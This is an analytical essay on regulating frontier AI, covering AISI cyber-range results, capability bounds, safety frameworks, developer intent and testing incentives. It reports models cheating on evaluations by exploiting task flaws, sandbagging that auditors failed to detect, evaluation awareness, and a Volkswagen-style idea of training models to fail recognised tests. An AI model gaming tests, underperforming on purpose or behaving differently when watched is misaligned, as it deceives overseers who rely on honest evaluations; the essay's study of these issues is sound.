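Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly, but a test sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar ones, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or confusing instructions.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network designed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help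 in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
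|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides reusing familiar tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the weights can do, not what a customer could get from the public product. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test proves that the models can take over a hardened but unwatched network from a favourable starting position, but an alert security team might still stop them.

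Within those conditions, 12 successes in a row are convincing evidence of a high success rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20. Testers could conclude much less from a string of failures. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, testers who run it ten times will see only failures about 60% of the time. An attacker who runs it 60 times, at a cost of about $10,000 ($168 a run), has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

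A single pass-or-fail test exaggerates the difference between a model that passes and one that fails, and it cannot distinguish between two models that both pass. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look like a complete failure and a complete success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes 226 hacking challenges that the company built around real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

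Capability is also harder to measure from a small number of runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the April network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. This difference could be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of those successes nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed an industrial-control network that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence that it had improved.

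A pass can also overstate what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in which models sometimes finished a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. Testers therefore need to read the record of what the model did before they count a success. In hacking tests, cheating can be hard to tell apart from legitimate success, because much of hacking is finding unintended ways into a system.

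### When nobody can set an upper limit

Regulators would often prefer an upper bound on a model's capability, so that they could clear the model as safe. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tried to find one quickly by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. It also misread some complicated instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure. METR concluded that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

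METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes and partly on the trend, since the results fitted an advance of roughly the usual size. Arguing from the trend is reasonable when progress is steady, but it would fail for a model that is much better than expected, which is the case regulators most want to know about.

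OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. Its safety framework rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" this level. AISI later said the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

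"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has shown". A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out an ability will restrict some models that lack it, while a developer that waits for proof will sometimes act too late. In April, AISI's test had shown that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks but, as Quinn reported, AISI could not say whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended ones.

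Hacking is also one of the easier abilities to test, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it, but they cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version as on its predecessor. Such judgments must rest on substitutes for the real task, so they probably have wider margins of error than judgments about hacking.

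### What outside testers get to see

Outsiders can test only the models developers show them, and only in the time they are allowed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release, while the models were getting harder to measure and the computing needed to test them more expensive.

METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including the model's written reasoning, for its September assessment. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. Its next assessment, of Mythos 5.2, appeared on November 9 but contained observations from September 23 about an early version of the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

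The conclusions may still be correct. A developer's internal scores may be far more informative than anything an outsider could produce in two weeks, and METR disclosed the arrangement. But relying on those scores makes the assessment depend on the developer's honesty and on how hard its staff looked. METR directed readers to its fuller October study of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

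### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

Experts can disagree about how far a new model has advanced even when they have plenty of evidence. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, sceptics suspected it was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on finding software flaws separately from the evidence on exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploit development and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

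It was hard to measure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because the organisations using it were also spending much more on looking for them. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations as part of a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and the number of publicly recorded flaws then rose sharply. Some or all of that rise may have come from the extra spending. A fair test would have given an older model the same budget and the same software.

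The absence of a catastrophe, the sceptics' other point, is only indirect evidence of what the models could do. The models may have been less capable than feared, but it may also be that safeguards worked, that defenders repaired their systems in time, or that few people tried to cause harm.

### Abilities that appear after the tests

A released model's abilities can grow while its weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues divide these later gains into three groups.

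- **More inference compute.** Users let the model think for longer, or run many attempts and keep the best.
- **Better systems around the model.** They connect it to tools, write better instructions or have several copies work together.
- **Restricted assets.** They combine it with things the original testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Google's Big Sleep is an example of the second group. In 2024 its engineers gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting agent was the first of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outside the big companies, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. Building such systems costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published.

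The effect of restricted assets is the hardest to estimate, because outsiders cannot test a model with data they are not allowed to have. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. That case is extreme, but it shows why a government and a developer could test the same weights and disagree in good faith about what the model can do.

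Testers can reduce the problem with better elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model, building good tools for it and paying for long runs. They can't try everything, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A tester might report, for example, that a small criminal group with $10,000 and a month probably could not use it to take over a hospital's network, but that a national intelligence agency probably could. A regulator can act on that answer. It can also recheck the answer as costs fall, which it couldn't do with a claim about the model's absolute limits.

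For released models, someone must also measure how much ability the safeguards hold back. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the safeguards, but it does not measure the ability behind them. The percentage also depends on which attempts OpenAI included, and the requests that got through may have differed greatly in how much dangerous help they produced. Safeguard strength and underlying ability are best reported separately, because a very capable model with strong safeguards needs different precautions from a model with little dangerous ability.

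### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score might also be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might train a model to do badly on certain tests, or the model might underperform on its own. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten ways to detect sandbagging. One team prepared models, some of which had learned to underperform, and another team tried to identify which ones had.

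The second team could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming. Further training worked better than observation if it used correct examples of the task being tested. Training on different tasks did not restore the hidden ability. Training on correct examples also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But the training did give a better estimate of what the model could do, which is what regulators would need to apply a capability rule. However, people had created the underperformance in this experiment, and underperformance that arose without their intervention might be easier or harder to detect.

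A model would have to recognise tests to underperform only in them. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

That figure doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and one that always wonders about tests would also do so during ordinary work. The thought would help Mythos 5.2 tell the two apart very well if it occurred in only 5% of real conversations, but barely at all if it occurred in 95%. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that four earlier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, distinguished realistic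 tests from real use barely better than chance. Newer models may have improved.

Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity for signs that it both treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far off the test results may be.

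Both percentages come from tests of how models behave, where the problem is more serious because a model that notices it is being watched may behave better than usual. In tests of ability, awareness matters only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Most students, for example, try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has also shown that it can, even if it suspects a test. Awareness does make failures less reliable as evidence, and they were already weaker evidence than successes.

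### How many flagged models are dangerous

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, a regulator adopts a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the regulator tests 200 models, roughly the number projected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and that 10 of them are dangerous.

The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Although the test is 90% accurate, only 9 of the 28 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous, because there are far more harmless models than dangerous ones.

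In general, if *b* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test flags and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags, then:

share of flagged models that are dangerous = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The answer depends heavily on *b*, which nobody knows.

| Dangerous models among the 200 | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
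|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | About 22 | 8% | 0.2 on average |
| 10 (5%) | 28 | 32% | 1 |
| 40 (20%) | 52 | 69% | 4 |
| 100 (50%) | 100 | 90% | 10 |

The same test is therefore much more reliable for a regulator that tests only the newest models from a few leading developers, where dangerous abilities are more common, than for one that tests every model above a fixed amount of compute.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the regulator gives the 28 flagged models a second, equally accurate test, that test will flag about 8 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones, so 81% of those still flagged will be dangerous. The improvement would be much smaller if both tests used the same poor tools or badly chosen tasks, because they would tend to misjudge the same models. The second test would also miss about one dangerous model, besides the one the first test missed.

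A regulator more worried about missing dangerous models could lower the threshold for flagging a model. The test might then catch 99% of the dangerous models while wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 67 of the 200 models, 57 of them harmless.

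## What counts as evidence of a developer's intent

Even a good capability test can miss dangerous models and flag many harmless ones, so regulators may hope to learn more from what a developer is trying to do. A developer's published plans, spending and products provide plenty of evidence of its intent, but this evidence is much more useful for establishing what the developer has already decided than for predicting what it will decide next.

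### Faking, hiding and reversing

The steps on the ladder of intent differ in how easily a company can fake the evidence, hide it or reverse the decision behind it.

| Evidence | Can the company fake it? | Can it hide it? | Can it reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statements | Yes, at no cost | Yes: private views can differ from public ones | At any time |
| A specific plan | Yes, until the promised date | Yes, in internal documents | Yes, with some embarrassment |
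| Committed resources | Only by spending the money | A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is not | Partly: the chips can do other work |
| Internal use | Yes, but it has little reason to | Easily | Yes, without outsiders noticing |
| Release | No | Only if it is limited to a few partners | Within hours for a hosted model, never for published weights |

A plan is more useful when outsiders can compare it with the result. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and grades the company's own progress toward them. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals. One was to start ambitious research projects on security, and the company then set more detailed goals for those projects.

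Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the company sets the goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could also commit to minimum staffing or investment. An auditor could check that promise against the payroll, and faking it would be expensive.

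Even real spending can leave a developer's purpose unclear. A company can truthfully say it built a data centre to serve customers, then use the same chips to train a new model the following month.

Internal use is the easiest step to hide. Under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. The reports must cover an unreleased model if Anthropic is using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research or determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. The company has 30 days from that determination to publish its analysis. Outsiders would therefore hear about the internal use only after it had begun, and only from the company they were trying to assess.

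A general release is public, but people can disagree about when a limited release counts as public. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, argues that this discussion came late because some partners had Claude Mythos Preview well before Anthropic announced it on April 7. The argument depends on whether giving a model to a few companies is a public deployment. A law whose requirements applied at release would have to settle the same question.

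### How the law infers a purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to infer intent, because a product's intended use determines whether it is a drug or a medical device. An oil sold to soften skin is a cosmetic, but it would be a drug if it were sold to cure eczema.

The device rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people or their representatives say and from how the product is designed and distributed. Suppose a company labels a wristband "for entertainment only", fits it with a sensor that can only measure blood sugar, and sells it through diabetes clinics. The FDA could conclude that the company intends it as a medical device despite the label.

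Some commenters wanted the FDA to consider only a company's promotional claims. The agency refused in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021), quoting four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority in that case had left the question open, but the FDA's regulations have treated the circumstances of distribution as evidence of intent since 1952.

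The FDA took six years to finish revising the rule. It struggled partly with what to infer when a manufacturer knows people use its product for something else. Under the final version, such knowledge can be evidence of intent. But if a device is already lawfully on the market for one use, the FDA will not conclude that its maker intends another use solely because the maker knows doctors use the device that way.

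The EU AI Act relies more on what companies write. Many of its rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers must also consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee, but only once the intended purpose has made the system high-risk. A provider could therefore avoid these rules by wording its documents carefully, which the FDA was trying to prevent.

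### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Neither approach works well for a general-purpose model, which may have no part that reveals its purpose as the wristband's sensor did. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity is "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Its design would therefore look like that of a very good programming assistant, even to an inspector searching for signs that Anthropic wanted a hacking tool.

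A developer's choice of customers reveals little about its intent if it sells the model to everyone, and its statements can disclaim a use that is already common. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly relies on them for decisions about health. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes this as a regulatory gap, because North American rules for medical software can exclude applications not designed for medical purposes.

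A developer can see from its records that people ask its chatbot for diagnoses, and this knowledge might count as evidence of intent. The FDA's exception for known uses protects products already lawfully marketed as medical devices, which an ordinary chatbot is not. But if knowing about a use were enough to establish intent, a developer that knows some customers attempt fraud and hacking would "intend" those uses even while trying to block them. A developer could avoid the rule with a disclaimer, however, if its knowledge counted for nothing.

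Adapting a model to one task does not fully solve the problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model for clinical use in the EU. Under medical device law, they are expected to identify and control the risks of a defined purpose, but the underlying model still has all its general abilities.

Intended use is easier to establish for a product than for the weights inside it. Regulators conducting an FDA-style inquiry could distinguish Mythos 5 from Fable 5, which have the same weights, by their distribution and filters. They would also easily identify the intent of a developer that had trained a model on attack code, removed its refusals and advertised it to criminals, but frontier developers rarely provide such clear evidence.

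### Published safety frameworks

Frontier developers make their most detailed statements of intent in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. In its framework, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not have them ready in time, it would pause training or delay release.

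Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are easy to trace because the company keeps old versions online. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy it updated that month did not publicly define ASL-4. The same update narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

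On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory study was also inconclusive.
- **Requirements it could not meet alone.** The research organisation RAND has described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".
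- **Politics.** Governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly.

Anthropic's policy says that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

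Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that binding promises are harder to get right than he had thought. He worries that a company may end up committed to measures that are very burdensome and do little for safety.

Some critics agree that the old promises were unworkable but still object to how Anthropic used them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for admitting the change in advance but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking a promise.

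That may overstate how firm the promise was. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They initially disliked the new version but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also see a loss in the change, since a real pause would have credibly warned everyone else. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect.

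"No commitments" is also a slight overstatement. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen.

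Other developers have also left themselves room to change their commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), repeats an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of walking back or working around their commitments in the past two years.

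A framework is therefore good evidence of how a company currently thinks about risk, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will do when a promise becomes hard to keep. If a law had exempted developers that promised to pause, Anthropic would have lost its exemption on February 24, even though it had the same chips and researchers as the day before.

Anthropic's staff also began using Mythos Preview that day. The matching dates do not establish that the company dropped its promise because of the new model. Karnofsky's year of lobbying suggests that the model was not the reason, and Anthropic later concluded that it did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

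### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a model that its policy would have let it release. Someone relying on the written policy would have expected less caution than the company showed.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. The project's aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

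Giving up sales is stronger evidence of intent than a statement, but the $100 million value of the credits depends on a price Anthropic set. It charged partners $125 per million tokens the model generated, so the credits could buy at most 800 billion tokens. Two months later it charged $50 per million for Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger. At that price, the same number of tokens would have cost $40 million. The donations are a smaller commitment, but their value is clearer because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's prices.

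Other motives could have produced the same decision. For example, Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It limited access on its subscription plans for that reason when it released Fable 5 in June, though there is no direct evidence that capacity explains the April decision. The restraint also applied only to outsiders. In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data.

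The general release came on June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement. Over the following month, access changed several more times.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the most capable Claude model |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Staff and selected defenders |
| June 9 | Selected defenders without cyber safeguards, the public with them |
| June 12 | No outside customers, after the government's export order |
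| June 26 | More than 100 approved American organisations |
| July 1 | The public again, with a stronger filter |

Nothing in this sequence made the technology less capable. A regulator that had eased its scrutiny in April because Anthropic did not plan a general release would have had nine weeks to prepare for one. That is a strong reason for regulators not to stop monitoring a capable model just because its developer has decided not to release it.

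But the June release was consistent with what Anthropic had said in April. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it had said then that it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards, and by June it thought its new filters were ready. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the filters were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would also catch some legitimate work.

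The public therefore got most of the new model's abilities in June, but not unrestricted use of the hacking skills that had worried Anthropic in April. The April statement was a useful guide to what would change the company's mind, but it gave no date, and Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. We also cannot tell from this case whether Anthropic would have kept waiting if the filters had failed, or if a competitor had released a similar model first.

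Anthropic's restraint is even weaker evidence of what other companies intend. ARI called it responsible but voluntary, and warned that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

### Accidents, divided companies and new owners

Looking for harmful intent is least useful when nobody wanted the harm. The companies whose agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, for example, meant only to run tests. In such cases, investigators can learn more by asking what a developer knew and what precautions it took. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. If it later trained such a system without better methods, that sentence would be evidence that it knew about the risk, but not that it wanted the result. A regulator would have to weigh such warnings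 together with the developer's precautions, because developers that disclose risks candidly would otherwise look guiltier than those that don't.

People inside one company can also have different intentions. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had written publicly that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". But Karnofsky always regarded the policy as a first version that Anthropic would revise. According to Karnofsky, some staff thought the security standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought its aim was more modest.

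The FDA's rule partly answers the question by focusing on the people legally responsible for a product and their representatives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the policy. Their recorded decisions are better evidence of the company's intent than an engineer's comment on a forum, though the comment still matters if the company benefited from letting people believe it. As in merger law, documents they wrote before a dispute should count for more than their later explanations.

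A new owner can change a developer's purposes without changing its models. FDA rules for medical devices anticipate this. A later seller who intends a device for different uses must supply labelling for them. A company that bought a frontier developer would immediately get the weights, chips and many of the researchers, but the previous owner's record of restraint would be little evidence of the buyer's intent. A regulator relying on intent would have to start its assessment again, while earlier tests of the models' capabilities would still be valid.

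Government pressure can make the evidence misleading even when the owner stays the same. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous warfare, its models would have served purposes it had rejected. Officials can also make a company look more cautious than it is. Someone who saw only the limited first release of GPT-5.6 would have credited OpenAI with a decision that officials had prompted.

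## How each kind of rule changes what developers do

When a law applies only under certain conditions, developers have a reason to avoid meeting them, and the easiest way to do so may not make anyone safer. Evidence about how developers respond is limited, because the laws are new and companies that avoid a rule rarely say so.

### Holding back a release, or staying under the line

If most duties begin at release, a developer can postpone them by using its best model only in-house. This is most attractive when the model speeds up the developer's own research, since it may then be worth more to staff than to customers. But a developer that doesn't sell its best model loses revenue, and its customers may move to a rival.

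Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos looks like this kind of avoidance. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dario Amodei described a four-month delay and said it was for safety. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was avoiding a legal duty, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because a developer that was avoiding one could have behaved in exactly the same way.

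A compute threshold gives developers a reason to train slightly smaller models. Companies have responded to other thresholds this way. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall just under US export limits, and drug companies' "killer acquisitions", in which they buy a rival to shut down a competing drug, were unusually common just below the size that required notifying antitrust authorities. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could get under California's threshold by cutting the run by about a tenth. One planning 10^27 FLOP would have to cut it by nine-tenths, which would not be worthwhile if the law mostly requires reports. Companies just behind the frontier are therefore the most likely to shrink their models.

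Redefining which compute counts is even easier, because the developer doesn't have to change the model. A developer just over the threshold might argue that compute used for synthetic data or failed runs doesn't count, and outsiders can rarely check. Reasoning models have also weakened compute thresholds, but avoiding regulation doesn't explain why developers built them, since OpenAI released o1 more than a year before California's law took effect.

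### The decision not to test

A rule that applies only when a developer knows its model is dangerous can encourage strategic ignorance, which means that people avoid information because having it would put them at a disadvantage. For example, a developer that has finished a model might choose not to test it for a dangerous ability, because finding that ability would make the rule apply.

- The test costs $2 million.
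- There is a 10% chance that the model has the ability.
- If the test finds the ability, the developer must carry out safety duties costing $200 million.
- If the model is dangerous and the developer hasn't tested it, the developer expects to pay $150 million in damages, after allowing for the chance that nothing goes wrong or nobody sues.

When the duties follow only from a finding, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

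Testing: 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 22

Not testing: 0.1 × 150 = 15

The developer saves $7 million by not looking. Now suppose the law presumes that any untested model is dangerous, so that the duties apply unless a test clears it:

Testing: 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 22

Not testing: 200

The developer now tests, and would do so even if the test cost $100 million.

These results assume that the test is always right, that the duties remove the danger and with it the liability, and that the developer cares only about its average costs. They also assume that the test has no other use and that courts don't punish a developer for failing to look. If *c* is the cost of the test, *p* the chance of danger, *D* the cost of the duties and *L* the expected liability, a developer facing the first rule will test only if:

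c < p × (L − D)

In the example, L − D is −50, so the developer won't test even if the test is free. Its expected cost would be $20 million with a free test and $15 million without testing. A government therefore couldn't increase testing by paying for it. The developer would pay for the test itself if the duties cost less than $130 million, or if the expected liability exceeded $220 million. Courts could raise the liability by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as American export rules do.

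Whether the developer's decision is bad for everyone else depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do. If the average damage is only $150 million, duties costing $200 million are too strict, and skipping the test avoids some waste. If the average damage is instead $2 billion and the developer expects to pay only $150 million of it, not testing costs society 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million on average, while testing costs $22 million.

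The prediction is consistent with the extensive testing frontier developers do now, because their present duties are light. If a finding led to only $5 million of extra work, testing would cost $2.5 million on average, and the developer would choose to test. Developers also need tests to improve their models and find customers.

Anthropic's old scaling policy was closer to the example, because a dangerous result could require the company to pause. Anthropic kept testing but eventually dropped the promise to pause. A company can't rewrite a statute, so a law with the same requirement would give it a stronger reason to stop testing for danger.

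### Tests that find nothing

Presuming danger solves only part of the problem, because the developer may choose a weak test. If a useless test costs $2 million and never finds anything, the developer avoids the duties and expects to pay 2 + 0.1 × 150 = $17 million, compared with an average of $22 million for an honest test. Someone other than the developer therefore has to set the standard for the test or check how well the developer ran it.

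Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company designing a product to pass a test. American regulators measured its diesel cars' emissions in a laboratory with a fixed driving routine. Volkswagen installed software, known as a defeat device, that detected the test from signs such as steering position, speed and engine running time. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but not on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

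Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

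An AI developer could do something similar to Volkswagen by training a model to fail hacking tests it recognises. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game suggests that testers might not notice. Volkswagen's fraud also shows the value of testing a product in ordinary use, where its maker can't predict the conditions. For AI, regulators would need to test the version that customers or employees use, without telling the developer which tasks they will set.

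A developer can also get a low score without fraud, by putting little effort into elicitation. It may be able to defend each shortcut as a way to save money, so a regulator would find bad faith much harder to prove than it was in Volkswagen's case.

### The economics of disclosure

Economists have studied the closely related question of whether forcing companies to reveal what they know makes them learn less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it finds, while under voluntary disclosure it can publish good news and withhold bad news. Buyers become suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked.

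An invented example shows how this affects testing. Suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns $36 million if buyers know the product is safe and $1 million if they know it is dangerous. It earns $12 million if they know that nobody has tested the product, and $7 million if the firm says nothing and they suspect it of hiding something.

| | Profit without testing | Average profit with testing | Most the firm would pay for a test |
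|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | $12 million | (36 + 1) / 2 = $18.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Voluntary disclosure | $7 million | (36 + 7) / 2 = $21.5 million | $14.5 million |

Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to a firm because the firm can hide a bad result, and because buyers are more suspicious of a firm that has no result to show. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers learn more from each test, but firms run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society.

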